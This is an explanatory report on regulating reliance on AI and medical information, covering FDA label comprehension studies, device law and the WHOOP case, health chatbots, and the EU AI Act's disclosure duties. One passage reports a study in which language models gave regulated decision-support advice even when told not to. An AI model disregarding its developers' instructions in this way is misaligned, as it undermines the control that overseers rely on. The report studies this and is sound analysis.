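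The label narrowly missed the target for its most important instruction, to call 911 immediately after giving the first dose. Although 90.3% of participants understood this, the lower end of the confidence interval was 87.9%, below the 90% target. Among participants with low literacy, 81.4% understood it. Of the 69 people who got it wrong, 44 said they would call, but only after waiting to see what happened or depending on whether the person woke up. The FDA accepted the label and asked manufacturers to look for clearer wording, but let them use the tested version if they found nothing better.

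The result also depended on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Following rules set largely in advance, they counted "acceptable" answers along with fully correct ones. By that standard, 96.5% of participants knew what naloxone was for, but only 60.1% gave a fully correct answer. If the FDA had required fully correct answers throughout, the label would have met only three of its eight targets. A loose answer may be good enough in an emergency, since a rescuer need not define "opioid" to save someone's life. But a regulator that sets a 90% threshold also has to specify which answers count toward it.

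Because the FDA published the label, every manufacturer could use it without repeating the whole study, but each still had to test the instructions for its own spray or injector.

### When a label is not enough

Until recently, a drug that people could not choose or use correctly from its label alone had to stay on prescription. Some of the advisers who rejected lovastatin in 2005 would have preferred to keep it behind the pharmacy counter, but FDA officials believed this would require a change in the law.

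The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) also lets a company ask to sell a drug without a prescription if it adds a condition that helps people choose or use the drug correctly. The agency's example is a questionnaire, possibly in an app, that determines whether the drug is right for the buyer. For a drug like lovastatin, it could cover the shopper's age, cholesterol level and other medicines, and block the sale if the answers showed that the drug was unsuitable. Shoppers would no longer need to interpret the label's criteria, though they would still have to know their cholesterol level and report it honestly.

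One complaint from companies is that the rule makes them first show that an ordinary label would not be enough, according to Citeline's *ACNU Rule Gets Review As Trump's 'Regulatory Freeze' Delays Effective Date*. This adds work, but it also stops companies from requiring a questionnaire for a drug that people could choose safely without one.

The rule was due to take effect on January 27, 2025. A week earlier, President Trump had asked agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The FDA moved the date to March 21, and then to May 27, 2025 (Livornese, 2025, *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again*).

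### Devices and dietary supplements

Someone can understand every word on a naloxone package and still waste the dose by pressing the plunger too early. So when a manufacturer applied to sell its naloxone product over the counter, it also submitted a human factors validation study, in which people used the product in a simulated emergency.

The FDA uses the same kind of study for medical devices. People who resemble the real users handle the finished device in realistic conditions and attempt its critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers watch them and then ask about any errors. The manufacturer has to explain why each serious error happened and whether a better design could prevent it. There is usually no pass mark, such as 90%.

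The FDA also expects manufacturers to first try to remove a hazard through design, then add protection such as a guard or an alarm, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. If regulators had applied this order to Autopilot, Tesla would have had to consider blocking Autosteer on unsuitable roads before relying on the owner's manual.

A 1994 law lets companies claim that a dietary supplement affects the body's structure or function, for example that it "supports joint health", without the FDA's approval. The label must say that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Companies do not have to show that buyers notice or understand this disclaimer. In a 2015 article in *Health Affairs*, Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that such disclaimers do not reliably communicate what they are supposed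 to.

A shopper with sore knees reads on a label that a pill supports joint health and then, in smaller type, that it is not intended to treat any disease. The disclaimer does not say whether the pill will help. A label comprehension study could test whether shoppers understand the disclaimer by asking a few hundred of them if they think the government has checked that the pill works.

### What a chatbot lacks

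Medicines are unusually easy to test in this way because they change slowly. Norgestrel tablets contained 0.075 milligrams of the drug in both 1973 and 2023. HRA Pharma tested the leaflet for Opill, its norgestrel tablet, in 2017, six years before approval. Although the drug had not changed, the FDA doubted how well the results applied to the final leaflet, because the company had changed some of the wording and design. A chatbot's maker may replace the underlying model several times in six years.

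A medicine also has few uses. The most important information about Opill fit into 14 messages, and the test of naloxone's label had only eight targets. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, and its maker may not even name an intended use.

The FDA's studies also need a right answer to compare with what participants say. A doctor can usually decide from a medical history whether a pill suits someone, although the FDA and HRA Pharma disagreed about some of the people in the Opill study. For a chatbot, the right answer depends partly on its success rate at the user's task, which often nobody has measured.

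Other parts of the method would carry over easily. A chatbot company can recruit people with limited literacy, ask them to explain their answers and set its targets before it sees the results. If it sold a chatbot only for answering questions about one medicine, the list of tasks might be short enough to test in full, though an update could change that.

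## Intended use in medical device law and chatbots that give health advice

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. A product counts as a device because of its intended use, which is the purpose for which its maker offers it, so a chatbot maker that names no medical use may avoid FDA review. Users' beliefs about what the software can do are not part of the definition and matter only indirectly, when the way people use a product helps to show what its maker intended.

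### How intended use makes software a device

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the statutory definition of a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Two apps that record a pulse in the same way could therefore have different legal status if one company sells its app for tracking workouts and the other for detecting heart disease.

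A company can't determine its product's intended use just by declaring a purpose. Regulators look for "objective intent", meaning what the company's conduct shows rather than what its executives privately had in mind. 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021) lets the FDA consider the company's labels, advertising and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither its labels nor its advertising.

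The regulation limits this last kind of evidence. If the FDA has already authorised a device, or exempted it from premarket notification, the agency will not infer a new intended use solely from the maker's knowledge that health care providers use it in a new way. This limit does not obviously protect the maker of a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised and that patients consult on their own.

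In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under a policy of enforcement discretion, the FDA also chooses not to apply device rules to other low-risk wellness products, even if the rules cover them. The wording of a claim can decide whether a product counts as a wellness product. An app marketed to help people manage stress does, while one marketed to help treat an anxiety disorder does not. The FDA warns that falling under this policy does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

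Another exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with medical decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors that monitor the body.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
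- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition makes reliance part of the legal test. A doctor who can see why a program suggests a drug may notice that the reasoning does not fit the patient. The FDA does not extend the exclusion to software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers, and treats such software as a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

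American law is therefore stricter about software for patients than for doctors. But a general chatbot can avoid the stricter rules if its maker successfully argues that giving medical recommendations was never the chatbot's intended use.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new versions of both guidance documents on January 6, 2026, and reissued the one on decision support on January 29. The documents explain how the agency interprets the law but do not bind companies or courts.

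Decision-support software normally has to give professionals options rather than a single directive. Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

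JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA has also stopped considering automation bias when it decides whether software merely supports a professional's judgement, but still considers it when deciding whether the professional can review a recommendation independently. The agency reasons that people with less time to consider other information are more likely to defer to the software. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore fall outside device rules, while one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a device.

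Under this approach, regulators take misplaced reliance seriously but seldom measure it. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need to test whether professionals can review the software's reasoning. At an FDA event in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations about what such tests should show. The agency does have detailed guidance on label comprehension studies for over-the-counter drugs.

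Deoras also said that a tool based on a large language model could qualify for the exclusion if it let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. A language model can easily explain its recommendations, but that may not be enough. If doctors respond to longer explanations as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did, giving them more to review could make them less inclined to question the tool.

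The FDA did not relax its position on software for patients. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* shows that the 2022 guidance already classed such software as a device, and Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the FDA had dropped a proposal to be lenient with some low-risk products for patients and caregivers. The 2026 changes for consumers came in the wellness guidance and resolved a dispute over a fitness band.

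### WHOOP's disclaimer and how the dispute ended

WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature uses heart rate and blood flow during sleep to estimate the wearer's blood pressure each morning, according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. WHOOP told customers that the feature was for wellness, not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

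The FDA rejected that argument in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter dated July 14. It held that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever its seller calls it. The feature's green, yellow and orange gauge supported this conclusion because it showed the reading against a target range. WHOOP's website also offered "medical-grade health & performance insights."

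The FDA held that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the product's design. It added that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which showed that the disclaimers were not working. The agency did not say how many people did so, but it judged the disclaimers by users' behaviour instead of assuming that customers would follow them.

The harm the FDA described depended on a mistaken belief. A person with hypertension who received falsely low readings might conclude that their blood pressure was normal. If a doctor then measured it as high, they might blame the high reading on nerves and delay treatment.

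WHOOP refused to disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive. They noted that less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables such as WHOOP's.

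The January 2026 wellness guidance departed from the warning letter's position, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). A wearable that estimates blood pressure may now qualify as a wellness product if, among other conditions, its maker does not offer it for diagnosis, claim medical-grade accuracy or prompt users to take specific clinical action. If the readings resemble clinical values, the maker must also have validated them.

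The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cited the new guidance and unspecified changes that WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling. The agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the modified version, but it did not concede that the original feature had been legal.

WHOOP's case shows that a disclaimer may not settle a product's intended use, but also that the FDA can change its view of which products need its oversight. The new conditions address what a company claims, how it presents a reading and whether the reading is accurate. None requires evidence that people with hypertension have stopped using the feature to monitor their blood pressure.

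### Applying the same test to a chatbot

Suppose a company states in its terms of use that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, but millions of people describe their symptoms to it and ask what is wrong. The table compares the evidence of this company's intent with the evidence in the WHOOP case.

| Evidence | WHOOP's original feature | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Company's statements | Denied a medical purpose but advertised "medical-grade" insights | Deny a medical purpose, though advertising about health could undermine this |
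| Design | Always produced a blood-pressure reading | Suggests a diagnosis only when a user asks about symptoms |
| Known use | Some people monitored their hypertension | Millions of people ask for diagnoses |

How people use the chatbot is stronger evidence of a medical purpose than how they use a blood-pressure reading, but the chatbot's design is weaker evidence. A blood-pressure reading has few purposes unrelated to health, whereas the chatbot also writes poems and corrects spreadsheets. Its maker can plausibly say that it designed a system to answer questions, some of which happen to be medical.

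That argument does not rule out regulation, because the FDA can assess one function of a product without treating every other function as a device. It could consider a chatbot's diagnoses separately from its poetry. This is difficult because the company has not built diagnosis as a separate feature, and a single conversation may begin with a recipe and end with a question about chest pain.

The regulation does not specify how many people must use a product medically, or how much the company must know about that use, before it establishes the company's intent. A court could reasonably treat known use as relevant evidence of intent without finding it sufficient.

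### Device-like answers and vanishing disclaimers

Developers might try to stay outside device law by instructing a model not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, found that two popular language models could readily be induced to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, across a range of scenarios. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a summary from Weissman's university, adds that the models did this even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies.

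The FDA worries most about automation bias in emergencies, when the user has the least time to check the answer. But someone whose companion has collapsed may need a clear instruction more than a list of options, so a device-like answer is not necessarily a bad one. The study shows that instructions to the model do not reliably keep a product within a non-medical purpose, but it does not establish how often ordinary users receive harmful advice.

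Chatbots have also largely stopped saying that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

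| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

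The researchers accessed the models through APIs, so they did not count notices that a company might display on its website. They also found that models that interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Dropping a warning as a system improves may be reasonable, but a user who sees no warning cannot tell whether the developer removed it because the model became reliable or because people found it annoying.

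The decline weakens the argument that a company clearly offers its chatbot for non-medical purposes. The company may still say so in its terms of use, but few people read those just before asking a health question. WHOOP's disclaimers failed to persuade the FDA even though the company had made its position clear to customers.

### ChatGPT Health and chatbots for mental health

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where people can ask about their health and connect medical records and fitness apps. The company says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the product's intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care, which would make it an unregulated medical device. They want the FDA to intervene.

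Their argument is stronger for this product than for an ordinary chatbot, because OpenAI cannot say that health questions are incidental to a product with "Health" in its name. The exclusion for decision support does not help OpenAI, because it covers only software for professionals. The wellness exclusion would protect advice about sleep or exercise, but it fits poorly when someone connects a set of blood tests and asks what disease they suggest. OpenAI's best reply is that explaining a test result helps a patient talk to a doctor and is different from making a diagnosis, although the same conversation can easily do both.

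The FDA has not resolved how its wellness policy applies to chatbots that give health advice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the agency's January guidance addresses wearables but does not specifically address AI-enabled products, and that developers and consumers do not always know which rules apply.

The same question arises for mental health chatbots. On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met publicly to discuss generative AI medical devices for mental health, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*. Participants asked how to distinguish wellness products from low-risk devices that the FDA leaves alone and from higher-risk devices that it reviews. The guidance issued two months later did not settle this for chatbots. The FDA also plans a pilot,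 TEMPO, in which selected digital health devices would operate under enforcement discretion while the agency gathers data on their risks and benefits.

Under the wellness guidance, a company can offer a chatbot to help people relax, but may face device rules if it claims the chatbot treats anxiety. A lonely or depressed person might have the same conversation with either product. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues therefore argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) that regulators should treat language models that provide therapy-like functions as medical devices. This approach would cover products that do more than their companies claim, but regulators would have to distinguish therapy from a sympathetic conversation.

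### Europe and Britain

EU medical device law also depends on the maker's purpose, but its definition makes it harder to infer that purpose from how people use the product. The Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose by what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The definition does not include a firm's knowledge of how people use its chatbot, so if the firm consistently disclaims medical use, EU regulators may find it harder than US regulators to treat the chatbot as a medical device.

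Britain takes a similar approach. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a model the developer had adapted or directed toward a medical purpose probably would be.

A 2026 review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explains that once a chatbot counts as a medical device, EU and British rules require its maker to provide evidence of safety and performance, and to control, assess and validate updates. Its authors doubt that existing language models meet the requirements for devices. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies a more basic problem, which is that EU law expects a maker to define a device's risks and then reduce and monitor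 them, but a model with general abilities can do many things its maker did not plan for, even after training for one medical task.

### What happened when people used chatbots to assess symptoms

In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, people who used language models did no better than people without them, even though the models had enough medical knowledge to help. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a sudden, severe headache. They had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

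The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
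| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people with chatbots on both tasks and was more likely to identify a relevant condition.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out relevant information, as they did in more than half of the opening messages in a sample of 30 conversations. A doctor would usually ask for the missing information, but the models did not reliably do so. Their advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

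More of the loss came after the models replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. The models typically suggested a couple of conditions per conversation. Many of these suggestions were wrong, and participants had trouble choosing among them. Some therefore failed to act on correct advice (under-reliance), while others accepted incorrect advice.

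Telling these people that the models were 95% accurate would have misled them about their own situation, because that figure, though true of the researchers' test, applied to a model that received every relevant fact in one message. Even then, the models chose the right course of action, the answer that mattered most to someone deciding whether to go to hospital, only a little more than half the time.

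Participants imagined an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or consult the chatbot for longer. The models also date from 2024, so the results do not show how well people would do with current ones. But greater medical knowledge alone could not close much of the gap, because the older models already identified a relevant condition nearly every time when they had all the facts. A newer model would have to ask better questions and make its advice easier to act on. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would perform, so these tests cannot establish whether a newer model does so.

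### Should widespread medical use trigger device rules?

People who favour regulation can argue that a company should be responsible for uses it knows about and benefits from. If millions of people ask a chatbot for diagnoses and the company continues to provide them, a disclaimer in its terms of use does little to protect anyone. The company can also use its conversation records to investigate what goes wrong, while an individual user sees only one answer. Device rules could require the company to test the product with ordinary people, as the FDA expects makers of other devices to do. A test like the Oxford trial would have found failures that did not show up when the models were scored without users.

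Opponents can reply that these rules would deprive people of useful information to prevent a smaller number of mistakes. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued similarly about blood pressure, saying that people should have access to "safe, science-backed wellness information about their health." A chatbot can explain a doctor's letter in plain language, translate a leaflet or suggest what to ask at an appointment. If answering such requests made any popular chatbot a device, its maker might find it cheaper to block them all than to seek approval for each new model. People without a doctor to ask would probably lose the most. Regulators do not treat medical textbooks and search engines as devices just because they help people diagnose themselves.

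The comparison with a textbook is weaker when a chatbot takes one person's symptoms and recommends a course of action. Readers know that a textbook wasn't written about their case, but a chatbot's answer can look like a professional judgement of it. Regulating the function of giving individual recommendations makes more sense than regulating every answer that mentions a disease.

If chatbots refused to answer health questions, how much people would lose depends on what they would use instead. Results from the Oxford control group suggest that in 2024, people with access to a search engine might have lost little when identifying a condition or deciding where to seek care. The trial did not test explanations of test results or advice for people who struggle to search in English, where the loss could be greater. People may also lose more from refusals now because models have improved.

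A trigger based only on the number of users would first cover the most popular chatbots, which may well be among the most accurate, and miss an obscure one that gives worse advice to fewer people. Regulators could instead use evidence of widespread use to decide which functions a company must test, starting with those where a mistake could keep someone from getting urgent care. The FDA could do this without requiring full approval for every health answer, as it showed when it let WHOOP keep a modified feature on the market.

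## The EU AI Act: intended purpose, instructions and notice that a system is AI

The European Union's AI Act, like its medical device law, bases many duties on the purpose for which a company offers a product. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers many kinds of AI systems, including general-purpose chatbots. Five of its articles affect what people know about a system.

| Article | What people learn | Who learns it | Systems covered | Start date |
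|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | How AI works and what its risks are | Staff of companies that make or use AI | All | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| 13 | The system's accuracy and limits | Organisations and professionals that use it | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | The danger of automation bias | People who oversee the system | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50(1) | That the system is AI | Anyone who interacts with it | Most interactive systems | August 2026 |
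| 53 | The model's capabilities and limits | Developers who build on it | General-purpose models | August 2025 |

An ordinary person who opens a chatbot at home benefits directly only from Article 50(1).

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act uses "provider" for the company that offers an AI system under its own name. Article 3, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documents. A company that advertises its chatbot as a tool for sorting job applications therefore gives it that purpose, even if the manual never mentions recruitment.

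The definition does not cover what users decide to do with the system, but the Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a tool for summarising patients' records, and busy doctors start treating its summaries as diagnoses. This counts as foreseeable misuse if the company could have predicted it. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse, but the Act places no equivalent general duty on providers of other systems.

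Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, while Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. A chatbot whose maker names none of these uses will normally fall outside both lists. If an employer uses it to choose between job applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would take on the provider's duties but would probably know much less about the model than the company that built it.

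EU lawmakers have recently gone beyond intended purpose for one kind of harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Although this harm does not depend on what the user believes about the system, the EU could write a similar rule for over-reliance, with duties that begin once a company can foresee a harmful pattern of use, whether or not it intended that use.

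### Instructions, oversight and staff training

Article 13 comes closest to requiring companies to disclose what their systems can actually do. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, high-risk systems must come with clear instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations, including their accuracy. Providers must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could make the system dangerous.

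These instructions are for "deployers", meaning organisations and people who use a system under their own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so Article 13 does not entitle private individuals to instructions for systems they use in this way. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes.

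Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and setting cause automation bias. They also question whether awareness is enough. The data-labelling experiment described earlier supports their doubt, because how often participants corrected the AI also depended on the effort involved, which a warning would not have reduced.

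Neither article applies yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*). The European Union says the changes were needed partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

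Article 4 applies to AI systems at every level of risk. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The 2026 amendment requires only measures that support the development of AI literacy. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, wanted a voluntary approach, while the European Parliament proposed a more prescriptive duty. Under the compromise, companies must make an effort, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that they do not have to achieve a specific outcome.

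The EU made the change because it considered strict duties unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for small ones. That is a reasonable concern for a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements. But under the new wording, a bank could train its staff, leave them as overconfident in its AI as before, and still comply. Article 4 covers employees and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, so the bank would not have to teach its customers anything.

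### What model makers must tell developers

Many companies build products on a general-purpose model made by someone else. Article 53 requires the model's maker to give these companies documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, its acceptable-use policy, the kinds of input and output it handles, and information about its training data. The list does not include success rates on particular tasks. Makers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the Act's most powerful class, which carries extra duties.

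None of this information has to reach users. A company that builds a homework app might learn from the documentation that the model is unreliable at geometry, but Article 53 does not require it to tell students. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, there is no separate developer to inform.

William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* notes that the Commission's guidelines encourage model makers to build transparency measures into their models, to make compliance easier for the companies that use them. These measures would identify AI and the content it produces, but they would not show where a model tends to fail.

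### The duty to say that a system is AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission explains how it interprets this duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026 as document C(2026) 5054. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

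According to the guidelines, the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid over-relying on it, and adjust their trust in it. The notice only has to state that the system is artificial and not human.

The duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and AI agents that deal with people while carrying out tasks. It does not cover systems without a real exchange between person and machine, such as spam filters, translation tools and route planners that answer a single request. A traveller who takes the wrong dose because a translation tool mistranslated a medicine leaflet would therefore have no right to a notice under Article 50(1). A notice would probably make little difference in this case, since most people know that a translation app is a machine.

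Companies can choose the form of the notice. A chatbot could begin by stating that it is AI, or a phone assistant could say so aloud. The information must be clear and must reach the person no later than the first interaction. The Commission considers several methods insufficient on their own:

- a statement that appears only in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that only a computer can read
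- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"

The Commission objects to the last of these because it does not explain the system's function or its implications for the user. A company that says plainly "You are interacting with an AI system" has probably done enough. The objection could be read as a call to explain what the system does well or badly, but the paragraph on what a notice must contain mentions only the system's artificial, non-human nature.

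### When AI is "obvious"

A provider does not need to give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. Under the guidelines, the provider first identifies the people likely to encounter the system, including foreseeable users it did not have in mind. It then considers how much an average member of that group would know and notice. The provider must assume less knowledge and awareness if the group is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

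The Commission gives the example of a diagnostic system used only by trained health professionals, who know that its suggestions come from AI. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify, because customers may think a person is answering. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify either.

Covington (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft on 8 May and took comments until 3 June. The table compares that draft (European Commission, 2026) with the final text.

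| Issue | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How to read "obvious" | Lists relevant factors | Adds that the exception is narrow and needs "almost no doubt" |
| Examples of obvious AI | Three | Five, adding assistants for trained staff and AI in home appliances |
| Video game characters | Obvious | Obvious only in single-player games where no other person could take part |
| A user asks if the system is AI | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required |
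| Reminders in sensitive conversations | "May be necessary" | Likely to be necessary, including for health, legal and financial advice |
| AI agents | Disclose that they are AI | Also disclose whom they act for |

Most of these changes make the duty stricter. The final guidelines also reject the argument that people recognise chatbots just because they know chatbots exist. A company whose chatbot is open to the general public will therefore find it hard to rely on the exception, even if most of its users know they are using AI.

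Other changes make compliance easier. The final text adds that a single prominent notice will usually be enough, and it no longer "strongly" recommends combining text, sound and images. It takes into account what a small company can afford. The Commission also wants to avoid "banner blindness", in which people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it.

The draft's helpdesk example concerned answers that users might perceive as "neutral or human-generated", but the final version narrows this to answers they might perceive as human-generated. Whether a shop's chatbot gives neutral advice or favours the shop's own products is a question about the quality of its answers, and users can be wrong about it even when they know the chatbot is AI.

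Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the Commission's attempt to clarify the duties but thought the draft would be of limited practical use to non-specialists. The final version has more examples and a clearer rule for doubtful cases, but it is 50 pages long. A small company would still have to judge what an average member of its audience would notice, and the Commission does not require companies to test notices on real users to find out.

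### Marking AI content, start dates and fines

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that AI generated them. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish. They must also label AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

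A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out ways to comply with these rules on marking and labelling, but it does not cover the notice a chatbot must give. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

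The Article 50 duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, and Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives a further date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection work across different systems. Chatbots already on the market had no grace period and needed notices from 2 August.

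The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000.

The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, which include most of the best-known ones. National authorities, to which anyone can complain, supervise most others. The rules became enforceable in August 2026 (Dent, 2026, *EU announces new rules on AI transparency*). As of early December, authorities have had only four months to investigate and decide cases, so it is too soon to judge how strictly they will apply the guidelines.

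### Knowing what a system is and knowing how well it works

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the guidelines would help citizens "know when they are interacting with AI." That is a more modest aim than preventing over-reliance, and the notice is more likely to achieve it. The notice can correct the belief that a machine is a person, but it gives no information about how often the machine is right. Correcting that belief matters when someone confides in a companion chatbot, or thinks an employee has promised a refund when a chatbot did.

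A notice can still affect reliance, because people have expectations about AI in general. Suppose the stakes are the same as in the earlier threshold example, so a customer needs to be more than 90% sure that an answer from a shop's helpdesk is right before acting on it. The customer thinks a person is replying and expects 98% of the answers to be right. After learning that the helpdesk is AI, the customer lowers this estimate to 80% and stops relying on the answers.

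The notice makes the customer avoid an expected loss of 2 per question if the chatbot is right 70% of the time, but miss out on an expected gain of 0.50 if it is right 95% of the time. The wording is the same in both cases and the customer reacts reasonably, so whether the notice helps depends only on the chatbot's actual accuracy.

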